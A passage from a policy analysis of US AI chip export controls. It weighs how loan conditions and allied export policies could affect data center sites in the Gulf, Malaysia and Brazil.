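In the Gulf, the conditions attached to a loan could matter more than the money. The public summaries of the chip agreements leave some questions open, such as who inspects the data centers and what the host government may demand. Lenders could settle these questions in the loan contract and stop payments if the host broke its terms.

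In Malaysia, lenders could require data centers to disclose their large customers and those customers' parent companies. If BIS accepted these disclosures as evidence, Malaysian cloud companies might get licenses sooner, and commercial banks might lend to them again. Malaysia would then improve on the developer test as well as the site test, if some of the computing power went to local developers.

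Among possible sites, Brazil could gain the most from cheaper loans, because borrowing there is expensive. A gigawatt site costs $14 billion without its computers. Cutting the interest rate on that amount by two percentage points would save $280 million in the first year, compared with about $213 million from a $30 discount on each megawatt-hour of power. But lenders would probably want Brazil to settle its taxes on imported servers first, and they might refuse to support a site whose main customer was Chinese.

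None of the three regions would pass the independence test this way. Japanese and South Korean lenders would lose money if a data center closed, so they would have a reason to oppose a sudden American cutoff. But the host would have to satisfy several governments instead of one.

#### Washington acts alone while allies sell

The situation in early December 2026 was closest to this one. Washington had written the November rule itself, and its partners had not announced matching restrictions on remote use. But the case was mixed, because the Netherlands and Japan already restricted sales of some chipmaking machines to China.

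Allied companies could sell turbines, transformers and cooling equipment to a host country, but not advanced AI chips that Washington had refused it. A Gulf state that lost its American licenses could therefore finish its power plants and data center buildings, but not fill the buildings with the best chips. It would not qualify as a site for American companies and would have too few chips to train frontier models.

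The policy would make some allies competitors of the United States in Malaysia. Allied governments might ask for the same exemption from chip licenses that American cloud companies have there. If they didn't get it, their companies could build in India or at home, and Malaysia would have fewer customers to choose from.

Brazil would have more suppliers for its grid and power plants, which would make it a better site for AI infrastructure. Its companies would still need American licenses for the chips.

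The effect on independence would take longer to appear. If allied companies sold China more machines for making memory chips, Huawei could export more chips by 2030, and Brazil and Malaysia would probably be among its first large customers. The Gulf states could afford to buy more, but they would risk losing a much larger supply of American chips.
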